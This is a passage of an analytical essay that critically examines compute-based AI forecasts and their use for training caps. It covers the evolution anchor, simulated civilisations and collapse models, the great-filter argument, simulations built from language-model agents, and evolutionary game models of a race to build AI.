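| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |

This choice alone changes the answer by a factor of 10¹⁰, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ is just below the smallest estimate in the table. Estimates of the human brain's speed vary about as much. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review by Ahuja and Schmidt, cites figures from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Cotra treats 10⁴¹ as the middle of a very wide distribution, with a long tail towards smaller amounts in case human methods need less compute than natural selection did.

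Even if we knew exactly how much computation animal brains performed during evolution, we could conclude that the same amount is enough for engineers only if simulating the animals' environment took little computation, evolution were likely to succeed a second time, and engineers wasted no more computation than evolution did.

### The cost of a simulated world

A brain's activity depends on what its owner sees, touches and eats, so a simulation of evolution needs an environment as well as neurons. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the evolution anchor leaves out the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much compute it would add. Running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft for the whole period of evolution would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would add 4 × 10²⁹. Either is a negligible fraction of the anchor's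 10⁴¹ FLOP.

But a single game world is too small for 10²¹ animals, each of which needs something to sense and act on. At the other extreme, the blogger meanderingmoose proposed simulating life molecule by molecule. Assuming 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplying by 10⁶ to cover everything else, and allowing one operation per atom per second gives a total of 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom is far too few.

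Defenders of the anchor reply that a generous environment could be simulated with as much compute as the neurons. This would only double the total, a small change next to the other uncertainties. It would allow 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for every square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to give each patch of 25 square metres a computer capable of running Minecraft. Divided among animals instead, the same compute gives each worm only 10,000 FLOP per second. If every worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the upper limit would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

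Shulman and Bostrom instead doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence looks much like nature. They expect that an artificial one built to reward abstract reasoning would work better and need less compute. That is plausible, but it changes the argument. The anchor is persuasive because evolution actually happened, and nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simplified world. Ahuja and Schmidt faced this problem when they tried to work out the smallest adequate environment. They gave up partly because the answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed rather than on what it did.

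### One success on one planet

A faithful simulation of evolution might still fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody exists to observe the failures on the other planets. If one planet in a million succeeds, an engineer should expect to need about a million runs, which raises the upper limit from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

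Philosophers disagree about how far our own existence counts as evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so observers can't infer the failure rate from the success on their own planet. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which in this example makes the hypothesis that evolution is easy 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more credible. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to settling an empirical question almost without looking at the evidence.

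Some biological evidence is informative despite the selection effect. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Evolving a clever animal from a primitive nervous system therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which happened only once, or the later evolution of human intelligence, which no other living species has reached.

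Timing gives another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explains by comparing the hard steps in evolution to locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes an hour and one that normally takes a million years will have taken about equally long. The time left at the end will be similar too, so a long remainder suggests few hard locks. The Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of planets that produce intelligence would have done so this early. That limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, and the number of reruns needed depends on both.

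The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, used a model of Hanson's to estimate the correction at up to six orders of magnitude. He added that it might be zero if everything relevant to general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, because a hard step is unlikely to have occurred in so short a period.

### Engineers against natural selection

Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of its selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and that it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no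 good basis for choosing among these figures.

Machine learning offers more direct evidence. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Animal brains, at a combined 10²⁵ FLOP per second, perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

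The main objection comes from Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite. She argues that evolution searched a much larger range of brain designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to specify that range. An engineer who searches too narrow a range may fail with any amount of compute. Copying evolution faithfully would avoid this problem, but the engineer would then need the compute to simulate its environment faithfully too. Still, the evidence that engineers can match evolution's efficiency is much stronger than the evidence that the environment would take little compute to simulate or that evolution's success could be repeated.

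### A ceiling from sunlight

Erdil also proposed a ceiling that doesn't depend on counting neurons. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of usable energy a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. Dividing one by the other gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then makes four reductions:

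| Reason | Divide by |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 100 |
| One FLOP takes many erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Using the smallest reduction throughout would give a total of 10⁴⁶, and using the largest would give 10⁴³.

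Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a human brain or body uses per operation, and obtained lower ceilings of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Their closeness to Cotra's 10⁴¹ is only weak evidence for that figure. A 20-watt brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would turn a billion years of Earth's sunlight into about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so the lower ceilings depend on large further reductions. The method also limits only the computation that nature performed. Ahuja and Schmidt say that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did, so a ceiling based on sunlight does not answer the objection about the environment.

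### What became of the forecast

Cotra built the anchors to forecast when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. The 2020 forecast had a median of 2052 and a range from 2036 to 2100. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which it was the second most common source that people deferred to on the timing of transformative AI. The evolution anchor had little effect on the median because it carried only a tenth of the weight.

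Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and compute-based models put AGI, a similar but not identical target, in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected it within four years. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) nevertheless credits the Bio Anchors report with getting the importance of scale right and predicting the AI boom.

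The lower anchors now look more relevant than the higher ones. If algorithmic efficiency has risen three- to sixfold a year since 2020, the short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ FLOP has fallen to between 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. The same reduction would leave the evolution anchor above 10³⁶, and even that reduction may be too large, since better learning algorithms do not lower the compute needed to simulate a world.

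### Enough compute and the least dangerous amount

Let C be the smallest amount of compute with which anyone could train a dangerous system using available methods. If every step of the evolution argument holds, and a system as capable as a human counts as dangerous, then C is at most 10⁴¹ FLOP. A training cap works as a safety bound only if it is below C. The evolution argument is consistent with C being 10²³ or 10⁴⁰, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a cap of 10²⁴, 10²⁷ or 10³⁵ is safe. It can only rule out caps above 10⁴¹. Raising the estimate to account for the environment or evolutionary luck loosens this upper limit and gives no reason to think that a smaller training run is safe.

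The ceiling is far above the compute used in actual training runs. David Sacks put the training compute of leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred trillion times less than 10⁴¹, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶. At Cotra's estimated rate, animal brains performed 10²⁷ FLOP in under two minutes. A regulator who treated 10⁴¹ as the point where danger begins would conclude that every existing model is far from dangerous, including those that already speed up AI research.

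A loose ceiling can still be useful for forecasting. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the biological anchors report but still defends its method. Someone who believes that human-level AI might need unlimited compute has to say which step of the evolution argument fails. For a safety cap, the harmful error is in the other direction, when a system needs less compute than expected.

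The lifetime anchor does not supply a lower limit either. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds uses 10²⁴ FLOP, which happens to equal MIRI's cap. That amount was enough for a learner born with everything evolution had built in, but this does not show that less would fail. A system can also be dangerous without matching a person in every ability, for example if it helps novices make biological weapons.

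The report's closest thing to a lower limit comes from experience with real models. Cotra gave almost no probability to amounts below 10²³ FLOP, because AlphaStar had used that much and no company had yet produced a transformative model. MIRI uses similar reasoning to justify its cap. This evidence bears on C only for methods developers have already tried. Cotra expected that amounts below 10²³ FLOP might become sufficient as algorithms improved.

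## Simulated civilisations that grow, collapse and recover

The evolution anchor concerns the computation needed to produce an intelligent system. Other simulations start with a technological civilisation and follow it for centuries to see whether it lasts. A regulator might hope to learn from them which conditions lead to collapse, and keep AI development away from those conditions.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures of human civilisation over 1,000 years to find out how much of that time the civilisation would be active, and therefore how often a distant observer could detect it. The ten futures come from an earlier paper with the same main title (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), which combined types of economy, government, society and technology and discarded the self-contradictory combinations.

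The simulation moves forward one year at a time and tracks two quantities, technological capacity T and a stock of resources R. In every year that the civilisation is active, T rises by a fixed amount r and R falls by a fixed amount δ:

T(t+1) = T(t) + r

R(t+1) = R(t) − δ

The civilisation collapses when its resources run out or a random catastrophe strikes. The probability of a catastrophe is the same every year. After a collapse, T falls to a fraction of its previous value, R falls to zero, and the civilisation lies dormant for a set number of years. The cycle then restarts with part of the original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different inputs.

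| Scenario | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Years until resources run out | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 0.3% | 333 | First collapse after about 200 years, nearly 10 collapses |
| Wild West | 0.1% | 467 | Collapses in every run |
| Golden Age | 0 | Never | No collapse |
| Living with the Land | 0 | 240 | 6.6 collapses, active 38% of the time |
| Transhumanism | 0.05% | 25,000 | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs, active 99% of the time |
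| Sword of Damocles | 0.5% | 1,600 | First collapse after about 200 years, 4.5 collapses |
| Restoration | 0.1% | 267 | First collapse after 223 years, 7.5 collapses, active 57% of the time |
| Ouroboros | 0 | 615 | 2 collapses, active 87% of the time |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0 | 692 | First collapse after 689 years, 1.5 collapses, active 91% of the time |
| Out of Eden | 0 | Never | No collapse |

The third column is the starting stock divided by the yearly depletion, and many of the results can be reproduced from it by hand. Deus Ex Machina starts with 900 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it runs out after 692 years, close to the simulated average of 689. It lies dormant for 70 years, then restarts with 35 percent of its original stock, which lasts 242 years. The second collapse is therefore due in year 1,004, just after the simulation ends. Random variation makes it happen before the end in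 about half the runs, so the average is 1.5 collapses. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because Blanco and colleagues set both their depletion and their chance of catastrophe to zero.

This agreement is good verification, but it also means that the simulation adds little to what the modellers assumed.

Technology, for instance, has no effect on whether a civilisation survives, because T does not appear in the equation for R or in either condition for collapse. Blanco and colleagues excluded the share of technology that survives a collapse from their sensitivity analysis because its effect was negligible, which follows from the equations. They also say they took their growth rates from the earlier paper, but that paper gives numerical rates for four scenarios, and only the rate for Wild West matches. For Deus Ex Machina, the earlier rate is 0.98 percent a year, while the simulation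 uses 0.11 percent. The discrepancy changes the technology curve but does not affect any collapse.

### How stories became parameters

Haqq-Misra and colleagues described each future in words and made no claim about how likely any of them was. To simulate these futures, Blanco and colleagues had to turn the descriptions into numbers. They assumed, for example, that a society ruled by one person recovers within 40 to 60 years and regains 10 to 20 percent of its resources, while one ruled by a small group takes 50 to 100 years and regains 10 to 35 percent. They cite general theories of government and social complexity to support these patterns, but say that the values are "not based on empirical observation". They likewise chose the chance of catastrophe by judging how exposed each society would be.

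The 200 runs don't make up for this, because they vary the starting resources and the depletion rate by about 5 percent and leave the chance of catastrophe fixed. The spread of the results therefore mostly reflects how much variation the modellers allowed. If the true depletion rate in Deus Ex Machina could be half or double the assumed one, the first collapse could come as early as year 346 or as late as year 1,385, after the simulation ends.

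In a separate sensitivity analysis over much wider ranges, the depletion rate and the share of resources regained after a collapse had the largest effects in most of the scenarios that collapse. The chance of catastrophe mattered most only in Sword of Damocles. Blanco and colleagues therefore suggest that reducing consumption may matter at least as much for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

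That comparison depends heavily on the rule that every civilisation recovers. In Transhumanism, a catastrophe makes a civilisation inactive for 20 years, so the civilisation is active 99 percent of the time. If catastrophes were permanent and still had a yearly chance of 0.05 percent, 39 percent of these civilisations would be destroyed by year 1,000, and on average they would be active for 79 percent of the period. The earlier paper left out extinction on purpose because it was about what living societies look like from a distance, but extinction is the most important outcome to include when the question is about existential hazards.

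### Detecting a civilisation and regulating one

The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations exist in the galaxy at a given time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Blanco and colleagues replace L with the time a civilisation is active. In their Living with the Land scenario, a civilisation would be active for 381 of 1,000 years.

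Blanco and colleagues argue that such interruptions help explain why astronomers have found no signals. But the effect is small. If civilisations are active 38 percent of the time, the expected number of detectable ones falls by a factor of 2.6, while other terms in the equation are uncertain by many powers of ten. Blanco and colleagues also note that only two of their ten scenarios avoid collapse entirely, although Haqq-Misra and colleagues had warned against drawing conclusions from how often a feature appears in the set. Still, the simulation is a reasonable way to explore how interruptions would affect a search for other civilisations.

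The model is much less suited to questions about AI. In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, a posthuman AI civilisation spreads across the solar system. Blanco and colleagues include AI misalignment among the dangers represented by the chance of catastrophe, but they set that chance to zero in this scenario. The AI civilisation collapses because it uses up its resources.

To be relevant to AI, the model would have to make the danger depend on what AI systems can do and on the precautions people take. Capability would have to depend on compute and research instead of rising by the same amount every year. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that steady growth may miss abrupt changes such as the arrival of AGI. The model would also need catastrophes without recovery, time steps much shorter than a year, and rival developers, which evolutionary game models of an AI race already include.

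Each addition to the model needs numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that training at 10²⁶ FLOP carries a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe a year and that a regulator will accept up to 0.1 percent. If the risk is proportional to compute, the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP. If it grows with the square root of compute, the cap is 10²⁸ FLOP, and if it grows with the square, the cap is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Changing the exponent alone moves the cap about thirtyfold, and a thousand-year simulation that assumes a value for the exponent would not help to estimate it.

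### From a silent sky to AI regulation

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett draws a conclusion about AI policy from the lifetime of civilisations. He proposes that AI is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation before it spreads through space. He assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early. He argues that AI improves faster than space travel, so a civilisation develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet and has nowhere to retreat to. He concludes that civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate by radio.

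In an article for The Conversation, Garrett explains a similar figure of less than 100 years as roughly the time between 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between stars, and 2040, when he estimates that superintelligence will arrive. He therefore bases the lifetime of civilisations throughout the galaxy on the history of one civilisation and a forecast of how it will end.

Garrett then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and an optimistic value for the biological and social factors is also 0.1, so the number of civilisations is about 0.01 × L. If L is between 100 and 200 years, the equation gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. This is consistent with the failure to find any signals, and Garrett calls for urgent global regulation of AI and for settlements on other planets.

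The step from the silence to the short lifetime is weak because very different assumptions fit the silence equally well. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer far lower values for the second group of factors. With the astronomical factors kept at 0.1, the equation gives:

| Biological and social factors combined | Lifetime of a civilisation | Civilisations in the galaxy now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 years | 2 |
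| 10⁻⁵ | 1 million years | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years | 0.1 |

Astronomers have also searched too little of the galaxy to rule out long lifetimes, even assuming Garrett's optimistic values. One of the searches he cites covered 1,327 nearby stars. If civilisations lasted a million years, his formula would give 10,000 of them among the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars, and a random sample of 1,327 stars would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including at least one. Searches for civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies reach much further, but their failure is little evidence against civilisations that stay near home.

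Single best guesses make the lack of any sign of other civilisations look more surprising than it is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, illustrate this by multiplying nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars and almost no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny. With realistic uncertainties, including lifetimes from 50 years to 10 billion years, they find a substantial chance that humanity is alone. They conclude that the lack of signs gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival.

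Garrett later used nearly the same calculation to support a different explanation for why no other civilisations have been detected. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) replaces the lifetime of a civilisation with the time during which others can detect its technology. If technology doubles in power every five years and becomes unrecognisable after improving a millionfold from when it was first detectable, it can be detected for about 100 years. The equation again gives about one detectable civilisation, but now civilisations may be common and last a very long time. The lack of detections is consistent with both papers, though only the first gives a reason to regulate AI.

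Disasters other than AI could also explain the silence. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers the danger that many individuals become able to release a lethal organism. If a million people can do this, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so, half of all civilisations end within about 700 years and practically none lasts 100,000. AI is arguably a worse explanation than biotechnology, because machines might outlive their makers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilisation with advanced AI and autonomous industry should be able to send out at least a few quiet probes. Garrett's explanation therefore works only if the disasters also destroy the AI, and he suggests that wars fought with AI could do this.

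The silence is also hard to use as an argument for regulation. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a filter that destroyed only 99 percent of civilisations would do little to explain an empty sky. If AI destroys nearly all civilisations, it destroys nearly all of those that tried to regulate it, so the silence would be evidence that regulation rarely works. Garrett's other reasons for regulation, such as the dangers of autonomous weapons, are more persuasive because they don't depend on aliens.

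### A test against one valley's history

Researchers can compare a simulated society with history when they have a good historical record. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model* (2002), Axtell and colleagues simulated the Ancestral Pueblo people, formerly called the Anasazi, in Long House Valley, Arizona. Their model, Artificial Anasazi, covers the years 800 to 1350, when the valley's population grew, shrank and finally disappeared.

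The model's agents are households of five people. Each needs 800 kilograms of maize a year, can store maize for two years, and chooses where to live and where to farm, with its field no more than 1.6 kilometres from home. New households split off from old ones. The program calculates each year's harvest on each type of land from a reconstructed drought index for the valley. Axtell and colleagues report that the simulated households closely follow the rise and decline that archaeologists found, and that differences between households were crucial to this success.

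Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and tested how much the households' behaviour contributed to its fit with the archaeological record. He compared it with a simpler model without household decisions, in which the population each year is the number of households the land could feed. The full model fitted only modestly better. Most of the fit came from the environmental data and from two parameters that adjust how many people the land can support.

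*Understanding Artificial Anasazi* lists best-fit settings that are far from the model's defaults. They multiply every harvest by 0.56 and raise the variation between harvests from 0.1 to 0.4. The modellers chose these values to match the population record, so the match is calibration. Validating the model would require testing it against data from a different valley.

The exercise still showed that the food supply can account for much of the valley's population history, and a model in which food did not limit the population would probably have done worse. It did not confirm the rules for how households behave, because a model without those rules does nearly as well. According to *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, critics have argued that Artificial Anasazi is only one candidate explanation of what happened.

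Janssen's comparison would also be useful for simulations of AI progress. When such a simulation takes a forecast of compute as an input, much of its output may follow from that forecast. A modeller can test this by removing the simulated laboratories and researchers and measuring how much the result changes.

### Civilisations of language-model agents

Modellers can also use large language models to simulate a society. They describe a situation in words and ask the model what a household or government does next, instead of writing rules for each one.

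*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in CosmoAgent, where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 plays civilisations with names such as Earth, Klingons and Three Body. Each civilisation has a worldview (pacifist, militarist or isolationist) and five quantities: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. In every round, the language model chooses how fast each quantity grows and whether to offer friendship, cooperate, attack or do nothing. A second agent checks these decisions and can send them back.

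Xue and colleagues compare the simulated production with the history of human GDP. Both show periods of exponential growth and plateaus, and they call this "compelling validation" of the model. But the similarity mainly shows that the program followed its instructions, because the checking agent's rules require GDP to grow exponentially and never turn negative. Growth is also built into the arithmetic. In one published decision, the language model multiplies production by 1.8, and ten rounds at that rate would increase it 357-fold.

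The result about war has the same problem. Militarist civilisations always attack weaker ones because the programmers hard-coded it. Xue and colleagues nevertheless present the attacks as empirical support for Stephen Hawking's warning that broadcasting Earth's location might be dangerous. Their experiment on slow communication is more informative, since the language models had some freedom in how to respond. Delays changed 62 percent of the militarists' public actions with GPT-4 but only 37 percent with GPT-3.5. For the pacifists' private decisions, the figures were 56 and 13 percent. With differences this large, someone has to show which model behaves more like a civilisation, but there is nothing to compare them with.

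Even without the rule about GDP, a match with human history would be poor evidence, because GPT-4 learned from text about the Industrial Revolution, economic growth and the world wars and can reproduce their course from memory. One militarist agent in CosmoAgent justified its preparations for war by calling its surroundings a "dark forest universe". That idea comes from Liu Cixin's novels, which also gave the Three Body civilisation its name, so the agent may have been repeating their plot.

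A developer could train a language model only on texts written before, say, 1900 and ask it to simulate the twentieth century. This would be a fairer test if the training data contained no later text, but it would still cover only one history. Artificial Anasazi has a milder version of the problem. Its households follow a few simple rules that contain no information about how the valley's history ended, but the modellers knew the ending when they tuned the parameters.

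AgentCiv, a project by the researcher Mala, simulates a society without trying to reproduce history. It places 12 agents, all run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on a grid of resources for 70 time steps. The agents have needs that range from survival to higher goals, but no instructions about how to form a society. They built 60 structures, came up with 12 innovations and all adopted a rule for governing themselves, and none of their 1,379 interactions was negative.

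Mala presents this as civilisation emerging without social programming. However, Claude learned about cooperation and government from human writing, and Anthropic then trained it to be helpful. Both could explain why the agents never quarrelled. Mala also changed eight parameters and fixed 17 bugs during the main run, partly in response to interviews with the agents, so it is hard to tell which results emerged on their own and which came from these changes.

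Mala proposes running thousands of simulated civilisations in parallel because humanity has had only one to learn from. These runs would show how much the outcome varies for one language model on one grid. But they would all share that model's training and therefore its biases, so they would not be independent examples of how civilisations develop.

### Correcting a simulation with real outcomes

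Companies run so many experiments that they can check simulated people against real ones. In an A/B test, a company shows two random groups of customers different versions of something, such as an advertising banner, and compares how they respond. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online shopping service. For each test, they created 1,000 agents, each based on a real customer who had taken part, and asked a language model whether that customer would click on each version.

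The simulation greatly exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. It predicted the right direction in 70 percent of the tests, while always guessing that the new version was better would have been right in 57 percent. The real measurements were so noisy that repeating an experiment would give the same direction only 69 percent of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement isn't clear evidence that the simulation could tell good versions from bad ones.

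Errors of size were easier to correct. Hut and Masoero first simulated the customers in the period before each experiment, when everyone saw the existing version and the company had recorded their activity. They fitted a formula that converts simulated activity into real activity, then applied it to the simulated experiment. After subtracting the noise in the real measurements, they found that this reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 of the 67 tests, making the typical error about nine times smaller.

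Some of this improvement may come from shrinking the predictions. Most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would probably also have beaten the uncorrected simulation. Such a correction also can't be expected to fix a prediction in the wrong direction. But Hut and Masoero could see how much the correction helped because they had the real result of every experiment.

Nobody can correct a simulation of a civilisation's fate in this way. The correction requires a record of how the same customers behaved under ordinary conditions, and checking it requires the results of many completed experiments. There is only one technological civilisation to study, and it hasn't ended. Modellers therefore have no data for fitting a correction formula, and can't tell whether a simulation exaggerates or underestimates the danger from AI, or by how much.

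We can learn very little about the yearly chance of collapse from the one available case. Humanity has survived the 66 years since 1960, Garrett's starting point. A civilisation would have a 72 percent chance of surviving that long if the yearly chance of collapse were 0.5 percent, the highest value in Blanco and colleagues' scenarios, and would be certain to survive if it were zero. Our survival is therefore only weak evidence for zero over 0.5 percent, and at the usual 95 percent confidence level it rules out only values above about 4.5 percent a year. The selection effect that complicates the evolution argument applies here too, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Nearly all of those years also came before the AI systems that a compute threshold is meant to control.

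Historians can add more cases by studying how often earlier societies collapsed and how long they took to recover. Their findings might improve Blanco and colleagues' figures for recovery after a drought or a war. They are a poor guide to AI, because none of these societies had anything like it and their collapses were regional. The Ancestral Pueblo who left Long House Valley could settle elsewhere, which would be impossible after a global catastrophe.

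## Evolutionary game models of a race to build AI

Blanco and colleagues' simulated civilisations contain no rival developers, although rivalry is one of the main arguments for regulating AI. A laboratory that spends months on safety may lose to one that skips it, so each may neglect safety even if all would prefer that everyone took care. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's gain depends on what the others do, can help researchers work out when this happens.

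Evolutionary game theory models a population whose members each follow a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Unlike classical game theory, it doesn't assume that players reason their way to the best move. Among animals, a strategy spreads because successful animals leave more offspring. In a model of companies, it spreads because companies copy those that do better.

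### How strategies spread

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to AI developers. Their population has 100 developers, who race against each other in pairs. From time to time, developer A compares its average earnings f(A) with those of developer B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f(B) − f(A))))

The number β sets how much earnings affect A's decision to copy another developer. If β is zero, A decides by coin toss. If β is large, A nearly always copies a higher earner and almost never a lower one. Occasionally a developer also picks a strategy at random, which modellers call a mutation.

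If mutations are rare, the whole population usually follows one strategy until another happens to take over, while frequent mutations let several strategies coexist. In both cases, the modeller calculates how common each strategy is in the long run and uses this as the prediction. To compare just two strategies in a large population, the modeller can use a shortcut: imitation favours the one that earns more when half its opponents use one strategy and half use the other.

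### The race and its three zones

In the model, two developers need W steps to reach a prize B. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s > 1 steps per round, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who tie split it. In each round, the developers also share a smaller market income b in proportion to their speed. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

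When the prize is much larger than the market income, b and c hardly matter. Average earnings per round are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

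p > 1 − 1/s

To find out which strategy spreads, add up each row. Imitation favours safety if B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and earns developers more than safe development would, so Han and colleagues argue that regulation would only hold back beneficial innovation. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without regulation. Adding a third strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, moves neither boundary.

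In one case from the middle zone, the prize is 10,000, the race has 100 steps, market income is 4, safety costs 1, the chance of disaster is 60 percent, and nobody inspects the developers. Two safe developers each earn 50 + 1 = 51 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 0.4 × (75 + 2) = 30.8. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) = 61 and leaves its rival with 0.6, so a developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. In an evenly split population, safe developers average 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9. With β at 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it 88 percent of the time, while an unsafe developer copies a safe one 12 percent of the time.

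At a 90 percent chance of disaster, an unsafe developer earns only 15.2 against a safe rival and 7.7 against another unsafe one. Safety now wins eventually, but this may take a very long time. A lone safe developer among unsafe ones still earns only 0.6, and by these formulas safe developers do better than unsafe ones only once they make up about a sixth of the population. In the model, enough developers eventually turn safe by chance to reach that share. A real industry in this zone could stay unsafe for years, even if safety would eventually win unaided.

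### How the boundaries move

| Speed of unsafe development (safe = 1) | Lower boundary | Upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

The lower boundary moves much more than the upper one when the speed gained by skipping safety changes. Suppose a regulator knew that the chance of disaster was 40 percent. The model implies that the regulator should intervene if skipping safety makes developers 1.2 times as fast, but should not if it makes them twice as fast.

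More competitors raise the upper boundary. With N developers, the 3 in the formula becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is about 11.4 for five developers. With five developers and a speed of 1.5, safety spreads unaided only above 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who wins. The lower boundary stays at 33 percent.

Other choices in the equations, such as how to value speed, matter at least as much as these numbers. Han and colleagues divide earnings by the number of rounds, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times as large. That makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race for an equal prize. If there is only one prize, it makes more sense to compare total earnings. Two safe developers then get B/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p) × B/2, so safety is collectively better at any risk above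 zero, and the lower zone, where regulation does only harm, disappears. Reaching the prize sooner may still have some value, and the size of that zone depends entirely on that value.

The disaster also harms only developers. In a variant, Han and colleagues let it destroy the safe rival's earnings as well, but this leaves the boundaries of a short race unchanged because the losing rival had earned little. If each disaster also did ten times as much harm to other people as to the developer, the lower boundary at a speed of 1.5 would fall from 33 to 3 percent. The upper boundary would stay at 78 percent, because developers who copy high earners ignore other people's losses. Leaving out harm to the public is the most serious omission for a safety threshold, which is meant to protect the public.

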